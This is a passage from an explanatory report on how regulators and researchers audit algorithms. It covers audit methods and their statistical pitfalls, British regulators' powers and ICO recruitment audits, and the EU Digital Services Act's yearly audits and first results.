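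Hannák and colleagues (2017) scraped TaskRabbit and Fiverr, two websites where people hire freelancers. They collected workers' profiles, ratings and positions in the search results, labelled gender and race by hand from the profile pictures, and used regressions to test whether either was associated with a lower rating or rank. They could not get the workers' locations. A site may reasonably show nearby workers first, but distance correlates with race in a segregated city, so part of any racial gap in rank could have come from distance. Researchers who scrape sites often face this problem, because they can control only for what the page displays.

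Scrapers also break when a site changes its layout. A more serious weakness for online safety is that a scraper collects either the public pages or one account's version of them, while the feeds that worry regulators differ for every user, so scraping suits search results better than a child's video feed.

A statutory power would remove the legal risk that had troubled American researchers, although the Institute thought a 2021 US Supreme Court decision had already largely removed that risk in the United States. Pappu and his colleagues considered going further and requiring platforms to build pages that are easy to scrape. They saw that this would burden the companies whenever they redesigned their pages, and that it would help firms like Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition tool for police from pictures on social media.

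#### API audit

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program request data from another without going through a web page. The report's example of an audit through an API is Gender Shades. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the same pictures to three companies' products, so they could compare the companies directly.

The company decides what its API offers and can change it at any time. The API may also return something other than what users see on the website, and an auditor can't tell unless she also scrapes the site.

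Ofcom's powers might let it order a platform to build an interface for Ofcom alone. The Institute imagined one that returned the recommendations shown to a sample of real users, with their identities removed and only relevant facts such as age kept. Ofcom could use this data, which no outside researcher could get, to answer its question about children directly. The platform would need engineering time to build the interface, and it would still choose the sample and supply the data, so Ofcom would have to check some of the data another way.

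#### Sock-puppet audit

The auditor gives each sock puppet a set of characteristics, lets it browse, and records what the platform serves. She can change one characteristic and keep the rest fixed, which makes this method closer to an experiment than scraping is.

Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, used sock puppets to compare the advertisements that people of different races and genders see. The researchers could not directly tell an advertising system a puppet's race or gender, so they worked out which websites each group visits most and had the puppets visit them. They then checked statistically that the puppets were receiving the kinds of advertisement typical of their group, before comparing the number and content of the housing advertisements. This check is the difficult part of the method. Without it, a finding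 of equal treatment might mean only that the system had not inferred the puppets' intended race and gender. A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring platforms to let it set these characteristics directly.

Critics object that the puppets' clicks may alter the system being tested. Sandvig and the Institute both considered this a minor concern on a platform with millions of users. The number of accounts matters much more.

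Suppose that Ofcom's staff script one set of accounts to behave like thirteen-year-olds and another to behave like adults, and record 1,000 recommendations for each set. Reviewers judge 60 of the children's items harmful and 30 of the adults', which is 6% against 3%, a gap of 3 percentage points. If each recommendation were independent of the others, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0092, or 0.92 points.

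The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.2 to 4.8 points. It excludes zero, so Ofcom would seem to have shown that the platform recommends more harmful material to children.

Now suppose that each set consists of 20 accounts with 50 recommendations each. The 50 are not independent. If an account happens to open one violent video early on, the software will offer it more, so a few accounts may hold most of the harmful items. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-account correlation, which is 0 if items from one account are no more alike than items from different accounts and 1 if they are all the same. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of

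1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9,

and the standard error by the square root of that, about 2.4. The interval now runs from about −1.4 to 7.4 points. It includes zero, so the finding disappears, although the counts of 60 and 30 have not changed.

Recording more videos from the same 20 accounts would hardly narrow the interval, which would still run from about −1.1 to 7.1 even with an unlimited number from each. Spreading the original 1,000 recommendations over 100 accounts per set, with ten each, would narrow it to between 0.5 and 5.5 and restore the finding. An inspector who expects a platform's lawyers to challenge her evidence should therefore spend her budget on more accounts and fix their number in advance.

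Even a narrow interval would account only for chance, so it would not show that the puppets behave like real thirteen-year-olds. Ofcom also could not tell from it whether a gap of 3 points breaks the law, or whether 6% would be acceptable if adults saw 6% as well.

#### Crowd-sourced audit

Real users can replace the programs. In a study by Mikians and colleagues (2013), 340 people installed a browser extension that recorded the prices they saw while shopping online. The researchers compared the records and identified shops that showed different people different prices for the same product.

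The largest example was Citizen Browser, a project by The Markup, an American newsroom that covers technology. The Markup paid over 2,000 Americans to use a browser that copied what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Its journalists could then compare, for example, how often Trump voters and Biden voters saw a given news story. They warned that a difference did not prove that Facebook had aimed the story at one group, since each person's friends also shape the feed.

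This design measures what people actually see, but the panel used desktop computers, so it missed what people see on their phones. Citizen Browser's developers also had to keep rewriting their code as Facebook changed its pages, and some of the changes made collection harder. A panel that represents a whole country and includes enough children costs more than most researchers can raise. A regulator could pay for one and fine a platform for obstruction. It could also order the platform to run the study on its own users, which would be cheaper, but the regulator would again have to trust the company's figures.

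### Who had done the auditing

In September 2021, while Parliament was examining the draft bill, the Ada Lovelace Institute sent it a letter with some early results of the survey. Civil society groups and academic laboratories had carried out the "overwhelming majority" of the audits it found, and industry laboratories had carried out none. The Institute surveyed only published work, so it could have missed audits by industry, since a company that tests its own recommendation system has little reason to publish the result. *Examining the Black Box* had mentioned compliance checks inside technology companies. Still, the finding shows that nearly everything the public knew came from people whom the platforms could shut out.

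Platforms had begun to obstruct outside scrutiny. Facebook had recently stopped a project by the German group AlgorithmWatch that monitored Instagram and a New York University project on political advertising. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked Parliament to let Ofcom penalise such obstruction and order platforms to give data to outside auditors. It also wanted Ofcom to vet commercial auditors and have the power to make a platform hire one.

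Only a few of the examples in the December 2021 report involve public authorities: Ofcom's surveys, the Trivago case and a study in which the British competition regulator used mystery shoppers to examine price-comparison sites. The Institute was offering Ofcom methods that others had developed for other purposes. It acknowledged that there was little research on online safety audits, and it did not settle how often to audit or how far data protection and trade-secret law would hinder audits.

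The Institute stated more firmly that a technical audit is only one part of an inspection. All six methods describe what a system does or what its designers intended, but a regulator also has to learn what the company knew and what it did about it. The Institute borrowed the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which someone has to explain their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. A published audit provides no such forum. If Ofcom's sock puppets had shown a clear gap between children and adults, Ofcom would still have needed the platform's risk assessment to see whether the company had expected the gap, and interviews to learn whether an engineer had proposed a fix and a manager had turned it down.

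Sandvig and others had developed the methods to hold companies to account without using legal powers, and the Institute showed where such powers would help. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes algorithm auditing as a research idea that developed into a regulatory mandate. In 2021 Britain was about halfway to such a mandate, with a list of techniques and a draft law.

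### Which methods suit a general-purpose model

The six methods assume a platform that selects from what its users post. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, instead generates its answers on request, and companies build it into thousands of products. The Institute did not consider such models in these reports, so the assessment in the table is an extrapolation.

| Method | Nearest equivalent for a general-purpose model | How well it carries over |
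|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reading the training code and the records of the training data | Poorly, because the behaviour lies in billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like code |
| User survey | Asking people how they use a chatbot and what went wrong | Partly, for the problems that users notice |
| Scraping audit | Collecting conversations that people have posted | Poorly, because most conversations are private |
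| API audit | Sending a fixed set of questions and marking the answers | Well |
| Sock-puppet audit | Changing one fact about an invented user and comparing the answers | Well |
| Crowd-sourced audit | Asking volunteers to donate their conversations or attempt set tasks | Partly, at a high cost in money and privacy |

Applied to a frontier model, the API audit is hard to distinguish from AISI's question sets. Participants in the 2020 workshop had proposed something close to a benchmark, a standard test for each type of harm that the inspector would write and the company would run. They also recognised that a regulator cannot verify a result the company produced by itself. To test a model, the inspector would have to run the test through her own access and make sure that she was testing the version released to the public.

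AISI's experiment with invented teenagers and career advice was effectively a sock-puppet audit. Such audits are easier to run on a chatbot than on a video platform, because the tester can state the user's age or background in the question and start each conversation afresh. The statistical problem is the same, except that results are grouped by question instead of by account. A thousand answers to 20 differently worded questions are not a thousand independent results, and a tester who treats them as independent will report uncertainty intervals that are too narrow, as Ofcom would have done if it had ignored the same problem with its 20 accounts.

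Methods that sample ordinary use are poorly suited to AISI's purpose. A platform regulator can use a good sample to estimate how much harmful material people see, but AISI wants to know what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. If volunteers donated 1,000 conversations and none contained help with a weapon, an inspector could rule out only a rate above about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 in every million. She would learn more from a few experts who spent a week trying to get that help. Donated conversations could, however, show her how a chatbot treats people who ask it about debt or depression, which the experts' attempts would not.

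The evidence on policies and processes would carry over to frontier AI with little change. An inspector could ask an AI company what it had decided a model must not do, which tests its staff ran before release, and who overruled whom when a result was bad. Asking these questions requires no new technical method, but an inspector would need a legal right to an answer, which AISI's testers did not have. The Ada Lovelace Institute later criticised model testing partly because it covers the model and omits much of what surrounds it.

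## How four British regulators planned to audit algorithms, 2020 to 2026

The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote its 2021 survey of methods for Ofcom, which was still waiting for the law that would give it inspection powers. Other British regulators could already demand data from companies and had begun to work out how to use this power to inspect algorithms. In July 2020 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, joined in April 2021.

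According to the DRCF (2022), its members wanted to cooperate more closely because digital services are unusually hard to regulate. This is partly because the regulators' responsibilities overlap. For example, an online shop that sets each customer's price from their browsing history could interest both the CMA and the ICO. But the DRCF has no legal status, takes no decisions and gives its members no formal advice. Any inspection the DRCF discusses has to be carried out by one of the four regulators, under that regulator's own legal powers.

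### What each regulator could demand

In a discussion paper of April 2022, *Auditing algorithms*, the DRCF set out its members' legal powers.

| Regulator | Powers in April 2022 | Algorithms it had looked at |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Demand information, including data and code, during an inquiry; compel interviews | Review systems at Amazon and Google; price-comparison sites |
| ICO | Off-site checks, on-site tests, interviews, recovery of evidence | Clearview AI's face recognition; targeted political advertising |
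| FCA | Demand information, visit firms, compel interviews, require a report from a "skilled person" | Algorithmic trading |
| Ofcom | Online safety powers still before Parliament | Sites that compare phone and broadband deals |

The CMA had to open a case, a market study or a merger inquiry before it could ask for a company's code, and a case required reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the law. The FCA is in a stronger position because it supervises firms continuously. It can also make a firm pay for a skilled person, an approved outsider who examines whatever the FCA specifies.

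A 2019 CMA case shows what such powers could achieve. Investigators found that some hotel booking sites ranked hotels by the commission the hotels paid, without telling customers, according to the CMA's blog post *Algorithms* (2021). The companies promised to disclose this.

### The ICO's auditing framework

The ICO had gone furthest of the four in writing down a method. Its AI auditing framework has three parts: tools for its own investigators, guidance for companies on AI and data protection, and a toolkit companies can use to check themselves. On governance, for example, an auditor asks whether senior managers oversee the system, who reports to whom, and whether the company keeps documents and audit trails. The ICO also recommends that a person have real influence over the outcome, because staff tend to accept whatever the software suggests, which researchers call automation bias. By 2022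 ICO staff were trying out the tools in what they called "friendly audits".

The framework follows data protection law, so it covers only systems that use personal data. The law already requires companies to write an impact assessment before they do anything risky with such data. They have to send it to the ICO only if a high risk remains that they cannot reduce. A company that thinks it has dealt with the risk can keep the assessment to itself unless the ICO asks for it. The American Algorithmic Accountability Act has a similar weakness.

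### How the CMA would investigate

In January 2021 the CMA published *Algorithms*, a paper on how software can reduce competition and harm consumers, and started a programme of work on the subject. Its data unit had 35 people by then, including data scientists, engineers and behavioural scientists. The paper sorts investigation techniques by whether the investigator has access to the company's data and code.

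Later that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute covered most of the techniques that need no access, such as scraping and simulated users. The CMA also described two others. An investigator can reverse-engineer a service to test it directly, or imitate its app, send requests with chosen data and intercept the complete reply. Researchers had used both techniques on Uber's surge pricing in 2015.

The CMA acknowledged that testing an algorithm from outside has limits. A site may combine what a customer types in with their location, device and past behaviour, so a tester does not know what data the algorithm received. It may also sort customers into groups without telling them, leaving the tester no output to observe.

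Some harms arise from the way several algorithms interact. A 2020 study of German petrol stations estimated that their margins rose by about 9% after they adopted pricing software. The increase occurred only at stations with local competitors, and not until about a year after the software had spread through the market. The researchers took this as a sign that the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other. Most proposals for inspecting algorithms assume one company and one system, but an auditor who examined one station's software might find nothing wrong with it.

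The CMA thought an investigator with access should begin with documents, including design papers, internal messages about the business purpose, records of the quantity the system was trained to maximise, and any audits the company ran itself. The investigator should then examine the system's inputs and outputs. The European Commission had shown how much these can reveal when it investigated whether Google favoured its own shopping service. Its staff analysed 1.7 billion search queries and simulated swapping the order of the results to see whether the number of clicks changed.

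Auditors can examine the code last. Automated checks that do not run the code cannot show how it behaves with the other programs it depends on, and running it on test data is generally more powerful. In a machine-learning system, the training data may matter more than the code, since the learning procedure is often standard and the bias comes from the data.

The CMA thought a randomised trial might be the most effective technique for many systems. The company would show one version of its software to randomly chosen users and another version to the rest, and any difference in outcomes beyond chance would be due to the software. Web companies run such trials constantly, so an investigator could ask for a new one or reuse the results of an old one. The technique is not among the Ada Lovelace Institute's six, and an outsider could hardly run such a trial without the company.

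The CMA acknowledged that even an investigator with access depends partly on the company's cooperation, and concluded that regulators need strong formal powers. It also warned that software tested in a controlled environment before launch may behave differently in the market, particularly if it reacts to competitors' software or keeps learning.

After finding a problem, the CMA could keep examining the company as part of the remedy. The paper's list of possible orders includes regular audits, access to real user data, interviews with developers and continuous reporting. The CMA might also require a company to change its system and appoint a monitoring trustee, an independent person who checks that the company makes the change.

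### Three kinds of audit

For the 2022 discussion paper, DRCF staff interviewed 14 experts and held two workshops, one with the Ada Lovelace Institute. They stated at the top that the paper should not be taken as a sign of any member's current or future policy. It placed no duties on companies and did not bind the four regulators.

The DRCF used "audit" for every kind of assessment, from a check of a company's policies to a study of its code, and for work by regulators, consultants and journalists alike. This undid the separation that the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed two years earlier, when it kept "inspection" for the broad examination by a regulator. The DRCF divided audits by what the auditor looks at instead:

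- In a governance audit, she checks whether the organisation has suitable policies and followed them.
- In an empirical audit, she measures the system's effects from its inputs and outputs.
- In a technical audit, she looks inside, at the data, the source code or the method.

The DRCF's summary gives an example of each, none carried out by a regulator: the EU's planned conformity assessments for high-risk AI, ProPublica's study of COMPAS, and Google's practice of having engineers review one another's code.

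A better example, also in the paper, is the CMA's work on Google's Privacy Sandbox. Google planned to remove third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites, from its Chrome browser and offer its own tools instead. The CMA worried about the effect on competition in advertising, so Google made commitments that provided for all three kinds of audit. A monitoring trustee would check how Google kept data separate and recorded its design decisions. Google and the CMA would use live experiments to measure the new tools' effect on publishers' revenue. Google would also run technical tests to see whether each tool worked as intended. Google has since dropped its plan to remove the cookies, so the arrangement never had to be carried out in full.

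Suppose an auditor examines an employer that uses software to score CVs. A governance audit might show that the employer's policy lets recruiters override a score but nobody has told them. An empirical audit might show that women rarely score in the top tenth. Only a technical audit could trace this to training data drawn from years of mostly male hiring. The DRCF suggested that regulators start with an empirical audit and go deeper if necessary. It considered a full technical audit too expensive for most uses.

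The results of any kind of audit go out of date. Companies retrain some models every week or even every day, and some models adapt on each user's phone, so each user has a slightly different model. The DRCF concluded that an audit certificate might need an expiry date.

### What was wrong with the audit market

Much of the paper concerns private auditors. Large consultancies and start-ups had begun to sell algorithm audits, and the experts told the DRCF about several problems.

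There were no agreed standards outside heavily regulated fields such as health and aviation. The DRCF concluded that without common standards an audit "cannot provide assurance, only advice". The standards that did exist tended to be general principles, and few gave auditors anything to test.

Anyone could set up as an auditor, and some in the trade feared a "wild west". Auditors paid by their clients also have little reason to find fault, as with the credit rating agencies before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Some of the experts thought that holding auditors liable for mistakes would make audits trustworthy, and others thought it would scare auditors off.

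A client and its auditor could also agree to leave a contentious feature out of an audit. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, hired ORCAA, the firm of the author Cathy O'Neil, to review its technology, then announced that the audit had found no bias in its assessments. According to press reports, the two companies had agreed to examine only one use of the technology, which did not involve analysing candidates' faces.

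The hiring company Pymetrics did better when it asked researchers at Northeastern University for a joint audit. The researchers took steps to protect their independence and made sure they could publish. They found that the software was not entirely free of bias but met Pymetrics's fairness guarantees, including the four-fifths threshold from American employment guidelines.

Another complaint was that auditors could not get enough access to companies' systems. Companies cited trade secrets and were more willing to give access when the results would stay private, so an auditor who meant to inform the public might see less than one the company had hired for its own use. Some clients could not have given full access anyway, because they had built their systems on code downloaded from the internet and kept no record of where it came from.

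Finally, an audit did little for the people a system had harmed. British data protection law lets individuals contest a fully automated decision that has serious effects, but critics said the law offered little to groups that a system had treated unfairly. The experts also wanted regulators to commit to acting on bad results, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had treated such action as the purpose of inspection.

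### Six hypotheses

The DRCF ended with six "hypotheses" about what regulators might do and asked for comments. Each one says only that "some regulators" may have a role, and each comes with a drawback:

- Regulators could explain how a company might use an outside audit to show that it complies with the law. In some fields, though, only a court can decide that.
- They could publish guidance on how outside auditors should work and report, which might be too general to help.
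- They could help standards bodies turn legal requirements into criteria that an auditor can test. Some requirements may not reduce to a test.
- They could offer auditors, campaigners and the public a secure way to report harms, such as a confidential database. The information might be poor.
- They could accredit auditors, who might then certify systems. If the audits stayed secret, this could weaken accountability.
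- They could expand sandboxes, in which a company tries out a system under a regulator's supervision. A company might have to go through several if the regulators did not join theirs up.

None of the six would have regulators inspect more systems themselves. The experts had said that regulators lacked the capacity to do this on the scale required, and the DRCF accepted delegated oversight as a weaker form of regulation that could cover far more systems than its members' own staff could. That is reasonable for a body with four small technical teams, but the plan depends on a market that the same paper describes as immature and unregulated.

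### From the discussion paper to the Online Safety Act

By September 2022 the DRCF had received 31 responses. A year later, the DRCF's *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023) described how its members had been recruiting. Ofcom employed close to 50 specialists in data science and machine learning, who had tried out a method for assessing software that estimates a person's age. The ICO had a team for AI and data science, and the FCA had data science units across the organisation.

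The DRCF made slower progress on the audit market. Almost a year and a half after asking whether regulators should accredit auditors, it had only begun to research which companies sold audits, what their services consisted of and how clients used them. Some members nonetheless expected to rely on such firms as skilled persons in investigations or as monitoring trustees afterwards.

In April 2024 the four regulators opened their next large joint project, the AI and Digital Hub. In this one-year pilot, a firm with a new product could put its questions to all four at once. The Hub was more like a regulatory sandbox than an inspection.

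Parliament, meanwhile, strengthened the regulators' individual powers. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA new authority over the largest technology companies. The larger change came with the Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023 and under which Ofcom can:

- order a service to hand over information, or to run a test and supply the results;
- watch from a distance as a service's algorithms work in real time;
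- require a report from a skilled person, at the company's expense;
- compel interviews, enter premises and carry out an audit.

A company that refuses risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and its managers can face prosecution in some cases. The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for most of this in 2020 and 2021.

The Act also gave inspectors rules to enforce, which the participants in the Institute's 2020 workshop had lacked. Under Ofcom's code for protecting children, in force since July 2025, platforms whose recommendations pose a risk should keep harmful material, such as posts that encourage self-harm, out of children's feeds. If Ofcom's simulated thirteen-year-olds now received such posts, Ofcom could ask the platform what it had done to follow the code. The Act does much less about misinformation aimed at adults, which was the workshop's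 subject.

The information power is harder to enforce against a company with no staff or revenue in the country. In an early use of the power, in October 2025, Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 plus a daily penalty for ignoring its requests, including one for the site's assessment of illegal content. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyers said that it would not pay. Because 4chan had not answered the requests, the dispute never got as far as examining an algorithm.

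### The ICO's audits of recruitment software

The ICO came closer to what advocates of inspection had imagined, but participation was voluntary. Between August 2023 and May 2024, its auditors examined companies that develop or supply AI tools for recruiters. When it announced the results, the ICO (2024) gave the number of companies only as "several", and its case studies do not name them.

The tools covered most of the hiring process. Some searched databases for likely candidates, some scored CVs or predicted candidates' interest in the job, and others scored interview answers or how candidates played a specially designed game. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the auditors checked the same ten areas at every company. These included security, contracts, what the company told candidates, how it trained and tested the software, how it dealt with bias, and whether people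 reviewed the results.

The auditors read policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and studied design documents and system specifications. The ICO does not list running the software among the main elements of its method. Under the DRCF's classification, this was a governance audit with some technical questions. The auditors relied largely on the companies' own tests of accuracy and bias.

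The ICO still found problems that testing with matched CVs would have missed. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Some companies had built databases by scraping millions of profiles from job sites and social media, usually without those people's knowledge. One company said it kept profiles for a year, but it restarted the clock at every update and so kept most of them indefinitely. Another had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on the tool being "at least better than random". The ICO accepted that this tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could change, but said such a standard would not usually be good enough for software that makes decisions on its own.

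The ICO's finding on bias tests matters most for other audits. Many companies tested for bias, often with the four-fifths threshold, but several did not know their candidates' gender or ethnicity and guessed it, often from names. The ICO judged these guesses too inaccurate to monitor bias and often unlawful.

The employer example from the New York law shows how guessing people's gender can hide a disparity. The employer's tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.70, below the four-fifths threshold. If the employer guesses gender from names and gets one person in five wrong in each group, the 1,000 people it labels men are 800 men and 200 women, of whom the tool passes 240 + 42 = 282. The 1,000 it labels women are 800 women and 200 men, of whom it passes 168 + 60 = 228. The ratio is now 228 / 282, or 0.81, which meets the threshold even though the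 tool has not changed. An auditor would notice the problem by asking where the gender labels came from, but not from the final table alone.

The ICO made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest, about nine, in part. They rated the audits between 9.0 and 9.7 out of ten on points such as how well the audits improved their understanding of the law.

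It is harder to say how much changed. According to its 2024 report, the ICO went back to certain companies where serious risks remained and confirmed that they had worked towards carrying out its recommendations. The ICO's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) claims that the companies have acted on every recommendation. It also describes a "startling lack of compliance" in some tools, which is harsher than anything in the 2024 report's summary. The ICO wrote the form to win a prize, so the report's more cautious account of the follow-up is safer to rely on.

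### Capacity and general-purpose models

These audits show that a regulator could inspect algorithmic systems with ordinary auditing skills and get companies to agree to changes, but the work was slow. The ICO needed ten months to audit several companies and published the results six months later. It could have used its legal powers but relied on consent, which made the work easier and probably biased the sample, since a company that expected a bad result had good reason to decline. The auditors looked at the suppliers of the software rather than the employers who used it, so they could learn only indirectly whether recruiters override a score. Even in 2025 the ICO described the method for auditing AI as "still in its infancy".

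The ICO left generative AI, including chatbots and tools that draft job adverts, out of the programme and said it was looking at these elsewhere. In one such case, it investigated Snap over My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, particularly children's. It closed the case in May 2024 after Snap had produced a better assessment. The ICO could investigate because Snap had put the model into a particular product with identifiable users, and the ICO's questions were about Snap's own duties.

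Some of the ICO's standard questions are harder for the company that built the model to answer. The auditors asked recruitment firms to justify each item of personal data by its purpose. A firm that scores CVs can explain why it needs a candidate's qualifications but not her photograph, whereas a developer that trains a model on much of the public internet, for uses its customers will choose later, cannot answer like this.

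Responsibility is also harder to assign. Several recruitment firms had wrongly classified themselves as data processors, which act on a client's instructions, when they were controllers, which decide how to use the data and have most of the legal duties. Some had tried to pass all responsibility to the recruiters. When a hiring tool is built on a general-purpose model, responsibility has to be settled among three companies. In 2022 the DRCF suggested that contracts could settle who must arrange an audit, but it was unsure whether this would work for openly published code, which comes without a negotiated contract.

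The four regulators also had no remit to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. In March 2023 the government had proposed to leave AI largely to existing regulators. The CMA could examine whether a chatbot company was misleading its customers, the ICO could examine how the company used their data, and the FCA could examine whether a bank's chatbot treated people fairly. The Online Safety Act 2023 gave Ofcom new powers over social media, search engines and pornography sites, but it did not cover chatbots that were none of these.

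## The EU Digital Services Act and its yearly audits, 2020 to 2026

While British regulators were asking whether anyone should accredit algorithm auditors, the European Union made audits compulsory for its largest online services. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2020, and the EU adopted it in October 2022. The DSA places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In April 2023 the Commission designated the first 19, including Facebook, TikTok, X, Google Search and Wikipedia.

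Each of these companies must hire an outside firm every year to audit it. The Commission can also investigate a company directly, with legal powers close to those the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted for Ofcom.

### From risk assessment to published audit

Under Article 34, a very large platform must study the "systemic risks" its service creates. It must do so at least once a year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression, as well as to elections, public debate and public security. They also include gender-based violence and harm to public health, children and people's physical or mental well-being. The platform must consider how its recommendation software, moderation, advertising and use of data affect each risk.

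Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks it has found. Suppose a video platform discovers that some teenagers who watch one diet video are then recommended a hundred. It could change the software that picks the next video, restrict what children's accounts receive, or check ages more strictly. The act lists such measures as options, and the company may choose among them as long as its measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

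Under Article 37, the company then pays an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with these and its other duties under the act, such as telling users why it removed a post. If the result is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not. Under Article 42, the company must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, together with the risk assessment, the measures taken and its reply to the auditor. It may remove confidential information from the public versions.

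The public therefore sees far more than it would under the American Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would leave the full assessment in the company's files. But it sees the risk assessments late. The first were due at the end of August 2023, and most readers had to wait another fifteen months for them.

### What the Commission can do itself

The Commission can also investigate companies itself without waiting for an audit. Article 40 allows it to demand the data it needs to check compliance and to have a company explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Under Article 69 its officials can enter a company's premises, examine records and question staff about algorithms. Under Article 72 it can monitor a company over time, including by ordering access to databases and algorithms and appointing outside experts to help. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide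 yearly turnover for breaking the act, and up to 1% for giving misleading information or refusing an inspection.

| | Yearly audit | Commission investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The company, because the act requires it | The Commission |
| Who pays | The company | The Commission, which charges large platforms a yearly supervisory fee |
| Access | The company must cooperate, but the auditor cannot punish a refusal | Legal powers, with fines for refusal |
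| Standard | The act, often through the company's own benchmarks | The act as the Commission reads it, subject to the EU courts |
| Result | A published conclusion on each duty, with recommendations | Binding commitments, an order or a fine |

The right-hand column describes regulatory inspection in the sense used so far. The auditor in the left-hand column may look at the same kinds of evidence, but is a contractor and cannot order the company to change anything.

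To help it interpret the information it obtained, the Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in Seville in April 2023, as part of its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. ECAT's data scientists, engineers and social scientists help enforcement staff to assess companies' risk reports, test recommendation systems and prepare inspections. They also do their own research on the effects of algorithms. ECAT cannot fine companies, but it works for an authority that can, whereas AISI's testers depended on developers' promises. The Commission rarely discloses what ECAT contributed to a particular case, so ECAT's influence is hard to judge.

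### The rules for auditors

The European Commission set out the detailed audit rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). It adopted them on 20 October 2023, about two weeks before Britain launched AISI, but the EU's Official Journal did not publish them until February 2024, when the first audited year was almost half over.

The company chooses its auditor and must first check that the auditor is independent. Under the act, the auditor must not have sold the company other services connected with the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must not do so in the 12 months after it. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. A firm that audits the company's accounts can also do this audit.

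The company must give the auditor access to data, including personal data, and to computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. It may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

An auditor has to reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", a standard from financial auditing that the rules define as "a high but not absolute level". There are three possible conclusions on each duty:

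- "Positive" means that the company complied.
- "Positive with comments" also means that the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the company's benchmarks.
- "Negative" means that the company did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor cannot reach the required level of assurance, they must explain why in the report. The auditor must also state the criteria, tests and evidence for every duty. The Commission provides one template for the audit report and another for the company's reply.

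An auditor of the video platform would first estimate her risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, based on how likely such a service is to break the rule, how likely the company's own checks are to miss a problem, and how likely she is to miss it herself. She would then test the company's checks, for example by seeing whether staff reviewed changes to the recommendation software as the policy required, and analyse records and logs. She would have to test the software itself, for example with a simulated teenager, only if she had "reasonable doubts" or thought it necessary. For such tests the Commission suggests scraping, simulated environments and attempts to defeat the system, which resemble several of the Ada Lovelace Institute's methods.

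An auditor who runs tests on a sample must justify its size and ensure it represents relevant groups, such as minors. That would be hard with 20 simulated accounts. The rules mention chat functions built on large language models, but only as part of a platform. The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models come from a separate law, the AI Act.

The rule that has caused the most trouble requires auditors to base their criteria for compliance on the company's own benchmarks. For instance, the act requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. An auditor who thinks 72 hours is too long can say so, but if Facebook meets its own benchmark, the conclusion is still positive, with comments.

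### The first round, 2024

The first audit results became public in late November 2024, a year after the British government founded AISI. On 26 November the Commission announced that the 19 companies had to publish them, according to Agence Europe's *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports* (2024). The deadline was 28 November. The officials who designed AISI in 2023 could have read the act and the draft audit rules, but not any audit results.

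The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist, audited Wikipedia. *From regulation to reality*, an article in Compact, a Dutch journal with ties to KPMG, classifies 18 of the 19 reports as negative, with adverse or qualified opinions. Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, independently reached the same number in *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* (2024), writing that every company except Wikipedia had received a negative overall evaluation.

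KPMG's later *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives a lower count, with negative overall opinions in 16 of the 19 first-round reports (84%). The difference probably comes from two reports in which the auditor gave no overall opinion but reached negative conclusions on some duties. Compact (2026) confirms that every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, so 18 is the better count of companies that failed at least one duty. KPMG audited TikTok and AliExpress in that round and advises companies on compliance, so it benefits if audits look strict and companies need more help. Scott had no such interest, which makes the count of 18 more credible.

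The overall opinion is a poor measure of how well a company did. For individual duties, KPMG found that 72% of first-round conclusions were positive, 17% were positive with comments and 11% were negative. A company can face about 80 duties. Suppose a very careful company has a 1% chance of failing each duty, independently. Its chance of passing all 80 is 0.99^80, or about 45%, so it would receive a negative overall opinion more often than not. At a failure rate of 11% per duty, the chance of passing them all is about 1 in 10,000. An overall opinion that is negative for nearly every company does not help a regulator decide whom to investigate, so the conclusions on individual duties matter more.

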